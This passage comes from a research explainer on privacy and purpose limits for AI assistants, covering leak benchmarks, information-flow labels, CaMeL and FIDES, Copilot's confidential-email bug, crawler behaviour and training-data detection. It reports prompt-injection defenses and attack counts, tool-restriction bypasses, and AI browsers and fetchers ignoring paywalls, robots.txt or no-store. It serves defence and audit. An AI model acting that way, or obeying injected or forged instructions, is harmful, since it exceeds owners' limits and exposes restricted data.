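A reply that reveals everything scores 0, and so does a reply that reveals nothing, so the model can earn a high score only by choosing between facts. The table gives leak rates on *PrivacyLens*, with helpfulness out of 3 in brackets:

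| Model | Original | Told to reason about what to share | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 47.9% (1.78) | 28.8% (1.17) | 31.1% (1.84) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 50.3% (1.99) | 44.8% (2.13) | 33.7% (2.08) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% (1.05) | 21.3% (1.29) | 18.5% (1.18) |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 52.9% (2.37) | 42.8% (2.27) | 33.9% (2.30) |

Training substantially reduced leaks in three of the four models, with little or no loss of helpfulness. This was better than most prompts achieved, and the training examples were unlike the test cases. But those three models still leaked about a third of the time, and the fourth, Llama, which started with the lowest leak rate and was the least helpful, did not improve.

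The single score has a weakness that *It Takes Two* (2026) tries to fix. A reply with half the needed facts and no forbidden ones scores 0.5, and so does a reply with all the needed facts and half the forbidden ones, although the second could be much more harmful. The researchers instead use two copies of the model as teachers. One copy receives reasons why the task needs certain facts, the other receives reasons for withholding the rest, and the model learns to match both. Their ideal is that forbidden information should make no difference to the reply:

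```
π(reply | allowed facts, forbidden facts, task) = π(reply | allowed facts, task)
```

Here π is the probability the model assigns to a reply. This method did better than the single score both on artificial examples like those in the training data and on tests with agents and memories.

Both methods require deciding in advance which facts are forbidden, and in this case an automatic process did that. For *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) instead recruited 599 annotators to compare pairs of agents' replies, mark leaks and omissions, and explain their choices. During training, an AI judge read the annotators' comments on each case before scoring the model's new replies. Small models trained this way improved on the researchers' own cases and on earlier tests.

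Two annotators agreed only 78% of the time on whether a reply leaked something. No model could satisfy both when they disagreed, so a leak rate near zero may not be a sensible goal for such cases. The annotators also saw the replies but not the files behind them, so they could not easily notice when both replies left out the same useful fact.

*Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that harmless-looking fine-tuning can weaken a model's privacy judgement on both *PrivacyLens* and *CIMemories*. A company that fine-tunes a model that had good privacy judgement would therefore have to test it again.

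### Whose norms do the tests use?

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu argue that much of this research uses the theory's vocabulary without its substance. They criticise researchers for substituting laws and surveys for norms, and also for how they define privacy. Of the nine works they reviewed, eight defined privacy as preventing leaks of sensitive data, limiting what a model shares, or complying with a rule, rather than as appropriate information flow. Several also used "context" to mean the details of one task rather than a whole area of life.

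A test based on leaks can count a disclosure as a failure even if the disclosure would benefit patients, because nobody has asked whether it would.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also doubt some of the measurements, because models can change their answers when a researcher rewords a question or reorders the options, and none of the nine works tested for both. They suggest asking each question in several wordings and accepting only an answer that most of the wordings produce. Their own *Privacy Bias in Language Models* (2024) proposes a way to audit which flows a model considers appropriate.

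Later work offers partial replies. *CIMemories* leaves out every case on which its three simulated people disagree, which removes the most doubtful labels but also the hardest cases. Tamber and colleagues argue that human judgement helps define what a privacy violation is, so training on it is more than copying a survey. This answers the complaint about automatic labels, but not the one that most people's preferences can be unfair to a minority. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) largely accepts the criticism and calls the theory "a distant ideal" for language models.

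Shvartzshnaider and Duddu do not dismiss the earlier experiments. They say parts of the theory can be useful for testing compliance or preferences if researchers claim no more than that. Most of their criticism also does not apply to the gap between models' answers and actions. This gap is measured by comparing a model's behaviour with its own answer, so it remains a problem even if the label is wrong.

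### The right recipient and the wrong use

Nearly all of these tests look for information that reaches the wrong person. The charity's notice restricts how the story is used, even by someone allowed to read all of it. A French translation and a summary would both go to a proper recipient, so a test for leaks would pass both. Training on the chat log produces no message for such a test to examine. A model could therefore score perfectly on these tests and still ignore "no AI summaries" every time.

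One part of *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* varies the purpose for which information is used. Models and people rated 98 statements in which, for example, a doctor collects health information either to treat the patient or for a commercial use. The correlation between GPT-4's ratings and people's was 0.47, and it rose to 0.76 when the researchers expanded the statements into short stories. This suggests that models have some sense of which purposes people accept. But the ratings are only opinions, and the same study found that models with good opinions could still leak information.

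Some newer tests of memory are closer to actual use. *PersistBench* (2026) tests whether a model brings remembered facts into unrelated subjects or agrees with the user too readily because of them. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model writing to someone other than the user leaves out the user's remembered preferences where they would be out of place.

A model can also use a fact without mentioning it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), researchers gave models random sets of remembered facts and tried to work out from ordinary replies which facts each model had received. They sometimes succeeded even for facts the replies never mentioned. The judge in *CIMemories* would miss these leaks, since it counts a fact as revealed only if the message states it in full.

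Suppose the assistant remembers that the reader asked about dialysis, and later suggests recipes low in potassium, which people with kidney failure often have to limit. The reply discloses nothing to anyone else, but it uses the earlier request for a new purpose, which the reader might welcome or find disturbing. The equation in *It Takes Two* suggests that a tester could detect such uses by running the same request many times with and without the remembered fact and checking whether the replies differ. The tester would need to control the model's input, which a provider can do and the charity cannot.

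## Can software around the model enforce a purpose?

Engineers can have ordinary software, rather than the model, decide whether each step is allowed. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) tested whether three models would keep to a list of permitted tools. Even the strictest prompt, which named the permitted tools and forbade the rest, left up to 37% of adversarial attempts unblocked. A separate program that hid the forbidden tools and checked every call cut unauthorised calls to zero.

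The charity's notice is harder for software to enforce than a ban on a tool, because the software has to determine the purpose of each request.

### Databases that ask for a purpose

Database researchers worked on this problem before today's AI assistants existed. Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues (2002), in *Hippocratic Databases*, proposed that a database store the purposes each person had agreed to alongside that person's record. Each query would also declare a purpose, and the database would return only the records of people who had agreed to it.

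Their example is an online bookseller. Alice lets it use her data only for her purchase, while Bob also wants recommendations. A query tagged "recommendations" finds Bob's books but not Alice's. A second table lists which staff and programs may see which fields for each purpose, so the shipping software gets an address but no card number. The database deletes Alice's order after a month and keeps Bob's for ten years, the period set for recommendations.

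Byun, Bertino and Li (2005), in *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection*, developed the idea into a general method. Ordinary access control asks which user may do what to which file, whereas theirs asks which purposes the data may serve. In a later version, Byun and Li (2008) let each piece of data carry several allowed purposes as well as explicit prohibitions. A simple form of the rule is:

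```
allow a request with purpose p   if   p ∈ allowed   and   p ∉ prohibited
```

For the patient's story, the allowed purposes would be reading, indexing and translation, and the prohibited purposes would be summary and training. Prohibitions are useful when purposes form a hierarchy. For example, the charity could allow "answering readers" but prohibit "summarising", which falls under it.

The weak point is the declared purpose, because a person can lie about it. Agrawal and colleagues imagine Mallory, a dishonest employee in customer service. When Mallory asks for card numbers, the database blocks the query, since only the billing software may see them. When Mallory asks for the email addresses of all registered customers, the query passes every check, because customer service regularly uses email addresses to answer questions about orders. The researchers therefore add a detector that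 compares each query with past ones. Customer service might normally look up fewer than 1,000 records a day, so Mallory's query would stand out.

An engineer who copied millions of chats for training under the purpose "translation" would stand out in the same way, but one who took a single chat for the wrong purpose would not. Byun and colleagues limit false claims of purpose by tying the purposes a person can give to that person's role. This doesn't help with an assistant, which translates and summarises in the same role.

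### When an action serves a purpose

The database checks only what the requester declared. In *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012) argue that an action serves a purpose only if it is part of a plan for achieving it. They describe plans with a Markov decision process, which lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probability of each result, and a score for how well the result serves the purpose. A plan for that purpose has the highest expected score and no superfluous steps. In a survey, people's use of the word "purpose" matched this definition much better than an older one, under which an action serves any purpose it advances.

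Suppose a hospital doctor may send patients' records elsewhere only for treatment, and owns a private clinic that analyses X-rays. In a model by Tschantz and colleagues, an X-ray is enough for a diagnosis 90% of the time. Otherwise the doctor must send it to the clinic, which finds the answer in 80% of cases. If the log shows that the doctor sent an X-ray that was already clear, no good treatment plan includes that step, so the auditor has proved a violation. If the X-ray was unclear, sending it was the right treatment, but a doctor who only wanted the clinic's fee would have done the same. The researchers call this "tenable deniability".

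What an audit can prove therefore depends on how the rule is worded:

| Rule | The log fits no plan for the named purpose | The log fits such a plan |
|---|---|---|
| "Only for treatment" | Violation proved | Inconclusive |
| "Not for profit" | Compliance proved | Inconclusive |

"No AI training" is a rule of the second kind. If a complete log showed that the provider deleted the chat as soon as the reader had the translation, an auditor could conclude that the provider had not kept it for training. A provider that keeps chats for years might want to train on them, or might only want to let readers find their old conversations. Tschantz and colleagues suggest that auditors concentrate on actions that only a forbidden purpose could explain, such as copying the chat into a fine-tuning job.

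The method requires a model of everything the company could have done, and even one doctor's options are hard to model. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011), an earlier report by the same researchers, also acknowledges that most people pursue several purposes at once, making it harder to tell which purpose an action served. An ordinary example is a provider that keeps chats both for its users and to develop its next model.

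The charity's restriction is easier to audit than the hospital's in one respect. Training and summarising are things a program does, so an auditor can recognise a training run without knowing why anyone ordered it.

### Labels that follow the story

A check at the database covers only the moment when data leave it. The assistant then turns the story into a translation, a log and perhaps a memory, and each of these needs the same protection. Information-flow control, which computer scientists have studied since the 1970s, deals with this by attaching a label to data and passing it to everything derived from them. If a label is a set of forbidden uses, the software combines labels like this:

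```
label(result) = label(input 1) ∪ label(input 2) ∪ …
```

With the label {no summary, no training}, the charity's example would run as follows:

1. The provider's software fetches the page, works out the restrictions and stores the label with the page. When it splits the text into passages, each passage gets a copy, so the notice no longer disappears with the last one.
2. The reader asks for a French version. The software classifies this as translation, finds no ban on it and gives the story to the model.
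3. The French text gets the story's label, because the story was one of the inputs.
4. The reader asks for a summary. The software finds "no summary" in the label and refuses. It would also refuse to summarise the French version.
5. The provider saves the chat with its label. Months later, the program that assembles training data reads the label and skips the chat.

The label covers the French translation, which a filter looking for the charity's English sentences would miss. The same would hold for an adapter, a saved memory or a set of practice questions made from the story, provided the software that made them passed the label on. The model also doesn't need any information about the provider's training plans.

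The first two steps still require judgement. In step 2, the software has to recognise a summary, perhaps by asking another model, even when the reader calls it a translation. In step 1, it has to decide whether a notice is genuine. If it turned every notice into a label, the clinic's forged line in the patients' forum would become a ban that no reader could argue with. Labels taken only from robots.txt or HTTP headers would be safer, though these formats can't yet express the charity's distinction.

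Text that a reader pastes into the chat has no label unless the provider recognises it or gives all pasted text a cautious label by default. Labels also work only inside the provider's systems, so the restriction doesn't go with the French version when the reader copies it into an email.

### When labels pile up

Suppose the reader next asks the assistant to summarise an email from their landlord. The story is still in the conversation, so it counts as an input to the reply, and the software refuses because of the rule about the story's page. Researchers call this label creep. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes its end point, where every piece of data carries every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything.

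Answers that draw on many pages have the same problem. If one page in five refuses training, and an answer uses ten pages chosen independently, the chance that at least one of them refuses is:

```
1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%
```

The harm depends on the restriction. If the training program skips 89% of such chats, the provider loses data but readers don't notice, whereas a ban on summaries that spread as widely would make the assistant useless for a common task. Providers can therefore apply "no training" broadly, but a run-time restriction needs much more precise labels.

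Dividing work among several AI agents can slow the spread of sensitive labels. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated teams of agents that pass information to each other. Once an agent received sensitive data, it kept the sensitive label for the rest of the task. The share of tool calls that introduced or carried the label was lower when most agents could communicate directly than when everything passed through a few intermediaries. Adding agents also lowered this share, as did giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents. But more agents and connections meant more links to monitor, and even the ideal arrangement could not prevent the labels from spreading. The simulation involved no language model, so it shows how labels behave under these rules but not how much work a real assistant would lose.

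In the reader's case, dividing the work would mean handling the landlord's email in a separate context that never contained the story. That works for an unrelated request, but comparing the patient's treatment with the reader's own requires the story.

The other remedy is to remove labels, which researchers call declassification. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for running agents safely, notes that earlier research sorts the rules for this by what information someone may release, who may release it, where and when. For the patient's story, the most important of these is who:

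- The charity could lift its own ban on summaries, although the patient might object.
- The reader has no good claim to lift the ban on training, since it protects somebody else.
- The provider's training team benefits from lifting it and should not have the power to do so.
- The model may have read a forged permission, so its word alone is not enough.

*SafeFlow* (2026) follows the last of these principles. A model may point to evidence that a release is safe, but its explanation cannot authorise the release. *Agent libOS* permits each release only once, for one exact text and one recipient. A provider could use such a release to give a summary to the reader who has relied on summaries since a stroke, without allowing everyone to get summaries of the story.

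Software can also remove unnecessary labels from a result. One method looks for the inputs that influenced a reply, then generates the reply again from those inputs alone. The summary of the landlord's email would come out the same without the story, so it wouldn't need the story's label. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) instead has a checker compare the outgoing text with every restricted record the agent has seen, to catch paraphrases and coded references as well as copies. Both methods make the labels less burdensome, but the decision again depends on an estimate that can be wrong.

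### CaMeL and FIDES

Several research systems now track labels on data as it moves through language-model agents, mostly to stop prompt injection. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes one of them, CaMeL, which uses two models. The first sees only the user's request and writes a plan. The second processes web pages and other untrusted material but cannot call tools. A separate program carries out the plan, records where each piece of data came from and checks the rules before every tool call. In AgentDojo, a standard test of attacks on agents, CaMeL blocked nearly all injections, with what *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls a "comparatively modest utility cost".

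CaMeL's planning model never receives the web page, so a hidden command in the page can't change the plan. Unfortunately, the charity's usage notice can't change it either. The notice would have an effect only if other software had already turned it into a label.

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), works in a similar way. It gives each piece of data one label for whether it is trustworthy and another for who may read it. Only people allowed to read both documents may read a result that combines them. If a tool returns data that would tighten the conversation's label, FIDES hides the data in a variable, and the main model sees only the variable's name. To translate the story, the main model could ask an isolated second model to translate the variable's contents into French, store the result in another variable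 and show it to the reader. The conversation would not take on the story's label, so the landlord's email would cause no trouble.

FIDES can also release very short answers, such as a yes or no, because they carry little information. This makes sense against injected commands, which need longer text, but less sense for privacy, since a yes to "does this patient have kidney failure?" reveals what the patient may most want to protect.

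Costa and colleagues prove that their method can stop restricted data from flowing directly to a forbidden place, but the proof doesn't cover what an observer could infer from the agent's actions. For example, if the agent read a private medical story and then opened a kidney clinic's booking page, someone watching might guess the illness. In AgentDojo tests, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent without the checks, and none succeeded against FIDES with them.

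The checks reduced usefulness considerably. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed with GPT-4o when nobody was attacking:

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack messages | 93% | 20% | 48% |
| Average of the four | 84% | 42% | 50% |

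The checks made the agent fail more tasks, and FIDES recovered only part of that loss. Some failures were intended, because many banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules forbid. Others happened because GPT-4o handled variables poorly. FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks was twice as large with o1, a stronger model, and current models would probably do better still.

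These figures are little guide to how much the charity's label would hinder an assistant, because in the tests FIDES hid data only for being untrustworthy, never for being confidential. By default, FIDES also doesn't check requests to a model or replies to the user, since it treats them as harmless. A summary consists of those two steps, so a provider would have to turn on checks for them to enforce "no AI summaries". Costa and colleagues say that their software could do these checks.

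### Microsoft's sensitivity labels

Companies already use a simpler form of labelling with Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. An organisation can mark an email or document "Confidential" and set a data loss prevention policy that keeps Copilot from processing anything with that mark. The author can still open and edit the file, so the policy is a purpose-specific restriction, although it forbids only one use, processing by Copilot.

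Telkom University's *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* reposts an administrator's test in which the policy worked. The administrator sent a confidential email about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content, so it still confirmed that the email existed.

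This protection failed in January 2026. Customers reported on 21 January that Copilot Chat was summarising emails marked confidential, and Microsoft tracked the fault as CW1226324. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails*, the labels were in place and the organisations had configured their policies correctly. A code error in Copilot Chat's "Work" tab still let the assistant take emails from the Sent Items and Drafts folders.

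Inboxes were unaffected, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* notes that sent messages presumably included whole threads, with other people's words in them. Neowin's *Microsoft is uploading your confidential emails to Copilot for summarization* reported that Microsoft began a gradual fix on 10 February. Microsoft had not finished by the middle of the month, and it has not said how many organisations the fault affected. Britain's National Health Service was among those that flagged it.

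TahawulTech's *Error sees Microsoft Copilot gain access to confidential emails* quotes Microsoft as saying that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorised to see". That may well be true, but the organisations had restricted what Copilot could do with the emails, and Microsoft's statement covers only who could see them. If someone at the charity had drafted an email about the patient and marked it confidential, Copilot would have broken the restriction by summarising it, even though only the person who wrote the email would have seen the summary.

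The software was supposed to withhold these emails before the model received them, but it failed to do so on one route, so the fault had nothing to do with the model's judgement. Enforcing a rule in software instead of in the model makes the rule more reliable only if the check covers every route to the data. For the patient's story, those routes would include the index, the cache, user-initiated fetches, pasted text, memories and logs.

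### Meta's Policy Zones

Meta has built labels into the systems that store and process its users' data. Its engineers first wrote checks at individual points in the code, using maps of where data travelled to decide which checks they needed (Meta, 2024). This worked on a small scale but required auditing a great many separate datasets. Meta then built Policy Zones, which uses information-flow control to enforce restrictions while programs are processing the data, instead of relying on audits afterwards.

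Engineers annotate the data with restrictions, and Policy Zones applies them both in the ordinary program code that first collects the data and in the data warehouse, where large jobs process stored records in batches. By July 2025, Meta was using the system at scale in its batch processing (Meta, 2025). An AI provider would assemble training data from chat logs in a similar batch-processing system, so Meta's experience suggests that the fifth step in the charity's example is practical for a very large company.

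Meta has found it hard to enforce purpose limits in software. *Policy Zones* (Waye, 2025), a talk by a Meta engineer, describes the difficulties of turning broad privacy rules into code, choosing units of data small enough to avoid label creep, keeping labels consistent across systems, and deciding when to change them. *Purpose Limitation with Policy Zones: What We Tried That Didn't Work* (Marsala, 2025), a talk by another Meta engineer, covers early versions. Both talks are Meta's own account, and they concern its promises to its users. A provider that wanted to honour website owners' restrictions would first have to attach the owners' terms to the data.

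Policy Zones and similar systems can stop an engineer from breaking a restriction they don't know about, which is probably the most common way for a chat to end up in the wrong dataset. They are much weaker against a company that describes its work misleadingly. A job that fine-tunes a model on readers' chats could run under the purpose "service quality", and software that compares only purposes would let it through. The provider could prevent this by treating any program that changes a model's parameters as training, whatever purpose its engineers declare. But the provider decides how to classify programs, who may remove a label and whether the checks run at all, and the charity sees none of these decisions.

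## Do companies keep to stated purposes, and can outsiders check?

To find out whether a provider still follows a restriction on the patient's story once the story is in its systems, the charity can read its own server's log and question the assistant as any user could. Most of what outsiders know about AI companies' conduct comes from server logs and from questioning assistants.

### What server logs show

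A server log records the time of each request, the page requested, the visitor's network address and the name the visiting program gave itself. A researcher can compare the log with the site's robots.txt file to find crawlers that requested pages the site's owner had asked them not to visit.

For *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), researchers set up two small websites. One site's robots.txt file refused all crawlers, and the other's refused each AI crawler by name. Nine AI crawlers visited unprompted between September 2024 and March 2025, and seven obeyed, including GPTBot and ClaudeBot. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, read the file but took the pages anyway. ChatGPT-User visited once without reading the file, although nobody had asked ChatGPT for the page.

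The researchers also asked assistants to open the sites:

| Type of crawler | Number | How many obeyed robots.txt |
|---|---|---|
| AI crawlers that came on their own | 9 | 7 |
| ChatGPT's and Meta's own assistants, asked to open the sites | 2 | 2 |
| Other companies' crawlers, used by apps in ChatGPT's store | 23 | 1 (20 never requested the file) |

In *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives* (2025), Kim, Bock and colleagues varied the robots.txt rules on their university's websites and tracked 130 self-declared bots for 40 days. Bots complied less when the rules were stricter, and AI search crawlers rarely requested the file.

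In tests by Chen and colleagues between September and November 2026, only Anthropic's fetcher requested robots.txt. The test sites allowed every crawler, so the results don't show whether any fetcher would obey a refusal. xAI's fetcher identified itself as Safari or Chrome and came from more than a thousand networks. The researchers recognised it only because they had put a tag in each web address they asked about. An ordinary site owner would probably have taken it for several human visitors.

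The large companies' behaviour mostly matches what they say in public. ChatGPT-User obeyed robots.txt when researchers asked it to open their sites in November 2024. In December 2025 OpenAI dropped its commitment to obey the file, and a year later ChatGPT-User no longer requested it.

### Counts from firms that sell blocking or licences

The most widely quoted figures come from TollBit, which monitors bots on publishers' sites and published *State of the Bots* (2026). TollBit also offers a paywall for bots and licensed access for AI companies, so it gains customers when publishers conclude that robots.txt doesn't work. Its counts may still be accurate, but this incentive is a reason to look closely at what they measure.

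| Period | What TollBit counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2024 | AI bots' requests that went against robots.txt | 3.3% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | The same | 13.3% |
| Last quarter of 2025 | The same | 30% |
| First half of 2026, European sites | AI page fetchers that reached forbidden addresses | About 15% |

The first two figures come from TollBit (2025) and the third from Digiday. For ChatGPT-User alone, the rate was as high as 42% in late 2025, according to TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*. The figure for 2026 uses a different measure, so it doesn't show that compliance has improved.

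Part of the rise could have happened without any crawler changing its behaviour. If a fetcher always ignores robots.txt and 3% of the pages it requests are off limits, its bypass rate is 3%. That rate rises to 30% if publishers add refusals until 30% of the pages are off limits.

PPC Land (2026) points out that TollBit counts every request for an address that robots.txt forbids as a bypass, whatever the company has said about its fetcher. The count includes OpenAI's fetches for users, which OpenAI openly exempts from robots.txt, as well as requests from crawlers that break a promise. PPC Land also warns against reading a low count as good behaviour, since only 9% of European sites refuse Claude-User and it has few rules to break there.

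Results also depend on the sample. The 2026 report covers 3,906 publishers, 456 of them European. In it, crawlers ignored the typical European site's rules nearly three times as often as a North American site's. According to Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds*, neither Cloudflare nor DataDome sees the same consistent gap in scraping between the regions. Both firms also sell bot blocking. The share of all web traffic that comes from bots is uncertain too, because no company sees the whole web. Fortune (2026) reports that Cloudflare says bot traffic overtook human traffic in June 2026, while the French technology group Thales says this happened in 2023.

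Abu-Fadel reports another figure from 2026, a count by ScalePost, a firm that tracks publishers' visibility in AI products. Crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about a billion requests to some 50 publisher properties in 30 days, and 0.15% of them were for robots.txt. That is 1.5 million requests, or about 1,000 a day for each property, while the protocol only advises crawlers not to rely on a saved copy for more than a day. The percentage is low because each crawler takes many pages for every check, not because they rarely check. It doesn't show whether those pages were allowed.

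### Articles from publishers that had refused

Researchers can also ask an assistant for a page it shouldn't have. For *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar (2025), of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, asked eight AI search tools to identify 200 news articles from excerpts. Perplexity Pro correctly identified nearly a third of the 90 excerpts from publishers that had blocked its crawlers. Perplexity may have fetched those pages despite the block, but it could also have found the same text quoted or republished elsewhere.

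In October 2025 the same two researchers tested AI browsers for *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls*. OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet both delivered the full text of a 9,000-word subscriber-only article from *MIT Technology Review*. The ordinary ChatGPT and Perplexity apps could not, because the magazine had blocked their crawlers. The site couldn't easily distinguish the two browsers from a person using Chrome, and it sent the article's text to the browser before covering it with a subscription notice.

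In the dispute over Perplexity's fetchers, Cloudflare reported undeclared names and what *terms.txt* (2026) calls "rotating source networks". A site that relies on crawler names can detect only the programs that use them.

Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, traced web pages without relying on the names of the programs that collected them. They built 20 websites about invented people and companies and gave each visiting program a different version. One program might read that Alice came from New York and another that she came from Los Angeles. If a chatbot later said Los Angeles, its information must have come through the program that received that version. The researchers required at least two matching details, each with 1,000 or more possible values, so the chance of a match by luck was about one in a million.

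After two months, the researchers questioned 22 chatbots, and 18 returned details from the sites. Ten of the 18 used versions that only a search engine's crawler had received. Some of these arrangements are public, such as Claude's use of Brave Search, but the one that let Perplexity return details shown only to Google's crawler is not. If the charity refuses every crawler Perplexity declares but stays in Google Search, Perplexity may still have the patient's story.

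The researchers then took ten of the sites offline and had the other ten refuse all crawlers. Over the next two weeks, 12 of the 18 chatbots kept returning details from both groups of sites. Only DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai stopped for both. The chatbots probably used copies made before the refusal, so this doesn't prove that any company broke the robots.txt rules, which cover fetching. But a charity that adds a refusal today probably won't see its pages disappear from answers soon.

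### From a fetch to a use

Even a perfect log would show only that a program took the page, not what the company did with it. Meta's crawls, like OpenAI's, can serve two purposes. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* found that Meta used the same crawler names when collecting training data and when opening pages for users. A line in the charity's log with one of these names could therefore reflect either a permitted use or a forbidden one.

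Companies also reuse what they fetch. Chen and colleagues asked about a new page from one account and then asked a different question about it from another. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI answered the second question from the stored copy without contacting the site again. If one reader asks for the story in French and another later asks for a summary, the charity's log could record only the fetch for the translation.

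A fetch also doesn't prove that the answer used the page. In the same tests, after OpenAI had downloaded the updated version of a page, about 60% of its follow-up answers still gave the old information.

A site can send the instruction `no-store` in the HTTP header to ask visitors not to keep a copy of a page. OpenAI and xAI ignored it. Anthropic also ignored it until 15 October 2026. From 17 October, its fetcher downloaded `no-store` pages on the researchers' own sites again for every question, but most of Anthropic's answers about such pages on other public sites still came from copies at least a day old. Outsiders can detect some changes in how a company handles pages if they repeat the same test often enough.

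Cloudflare is also trying to control what bots do with pages after collecting them. Since July 2026 it has been adding a signal with three levels, under which a bot may store nothing, may index and quote with a link, or may reproduce the page in full. PPC Land reports that bots found abusing the signals lose their verified status. But Cloudflare sees only requests, so it would have to find the copied text in a company's products to know that a bot had kept too much. Customers noticed the fault in Microsoft's Copilot because it showed them summaries of confidential emails. Users can't see training in the same way, so outsiders have to look for its effects in the model.

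### Membership inference

Membership inference means trying to work out from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. Training lowers the loss on a text, so in the simplest test, a low loss on the patient's story counts as a sign of training. But ordinary phrases also have a low loss, even if the model wasn't trained on that text. Better tests compare the model with reference models trained without the text.

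Researchers often report accuracy as the AUC, the chance that a test gives a random training text a higher score than a random text from outside the training data. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

In *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023), Shi, Ajith and colleagues tested whether a model had trained on a text by looking at the text's least probable words, because a model should find fewer words very unlikely in a text it has trained on. Their method reached an AUC of 0.88 (0.5 is chance) on excerpts from books with a version of GPT-3. However, the books outside the training data were all from 2023, so the test may partly have detected recent books. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), Das, Zhang and Tramèr showed that on benchmarks built this way, simple programs that never used the model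 did better than the published tests, for example by looking for dates in the text.

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) examines whether tests can tell texts a model was trained on from texts it wasn't, with both groups taken from the same collection. On models with up to 12 billion parameters, most tests scored below 0.6, where 0.5 is random guessing. The researchers attribute this to the size of the training data, which a model typically goes through only about once, and to similar passages appearing both inside and outside it.

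Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) partly disagree. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, they trained many reference models and did clearly better than guessing on models with up to 1 billion parameters. But the AUC stayed below 0.7 in realistic conditions, and even at 0.7 the test ranks an outside text above a training text three times in ten. The charity also couldn't train reference models comparable to a commercial assistant's model.

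Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. To use a test as proof, the charity has to know how often the test gives a false alarm. That would require versions of the provider's model trained without the patient's story, which nobody has. They accept as better evidence a model's word-for-word reproduction of a long passage, or a text that was chosen at random and planted in advance.

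### Planted strings

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2019) developed the idea of planting random text in *The Secret Sharer*. A publisher makes 100 similar random strings, picks one by lot, puts it on a page and keeps the other 99 secret. After the provider releases a model, the publisher has the model assign a probability to all 100 and ranks them. If the model never trained on the page, the planted string is no more likely to come first than any other, so it has a 1% chance. Carlini and colleagues express the result in bits, as a measure they call exposure:

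```
exposure = log2(number of strings) − log2(rank of the planted string)
```

First place among 100 gives about 6.6 bits and last place gives 0.

One first place is weak evidence, so the charity would plant strings on many pages. Suppose it plants 100, each with its own 99 look-alikes. If the model trained on none of them, the expected number of first places is 100 × 1% = 1. The chance of getting at least eight is:

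```
P(X ≥ 8) = Σ (k = 8 to 100)  C(100, k) · 0.01^k · 0.99^(100−k)  ≈ 0.000008
```

| First places out of 100 | Chance if no training took place |
|---|---|
| At least 1 | 63% |
| At least 4 | 1.8% |
| At least 8 | 0.0008% |

Eight or more would happen by luck less than once in 100,000 trials. The calculation depends only on the charity having chosen at random and kept the look-alikes off the web, not on how the model works.

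The test can show that the strings were in the training data but not how they got there. A reader could have pasted the page into a chat, or the provider could have bought a collection that someone else had scraped. Seiden and colleagues suggest running their method for longer to study training. If the charity gave each crawler a different string, the string that ranked first could also show which crawler had supplied the text.

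### Traps and watermarks

A model rarely memorises a string that appears only once in its training data. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* by hiding invented sentences in books and training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them. Existing tests couldn't detect medium-length traps repeated 100 times, but traps of 100 tokens repeated 1,000 times were detectable with an AUC of 0.75. A page about a patient would rarely be repeated that often, and companies commonly remove exact duplicates from their data before training.

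A data watermark spreads the mark over a whole collection. In *Proving Membership in LLM Pretraining Data via Data Watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) add a random sequence to many documents or replace some letters with look-alike characters from other alphabets. As in the ranking test, they compare the model's loss on the chosen mark with its loss on random alternatives. In BLOOM, a public model with 176 billion parameters, they could reliably detect random-looking codes that appeared at least 90 times in its training data. Most readers won't notice the swapped letters, but a screen reader may mispronounce the words, which makes this method a poor choice for a patients' charity.

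| Method | Needed in advance | Reported detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference on ordinary text | Nothing | AUC mostly below 0.6, or below 0.7 with strong tests | Unknown for a commercial model |
| Ranked canary strings | Random strings, with secret look-alikes | Depends on how often each string appears | 1 in 100 for each string, with 99 look-alikes |
| Copyright traps | Long invented sentences | AUC 0.75 after 1,000 repetitions | Can be fixed, if the owner picks traps at random |
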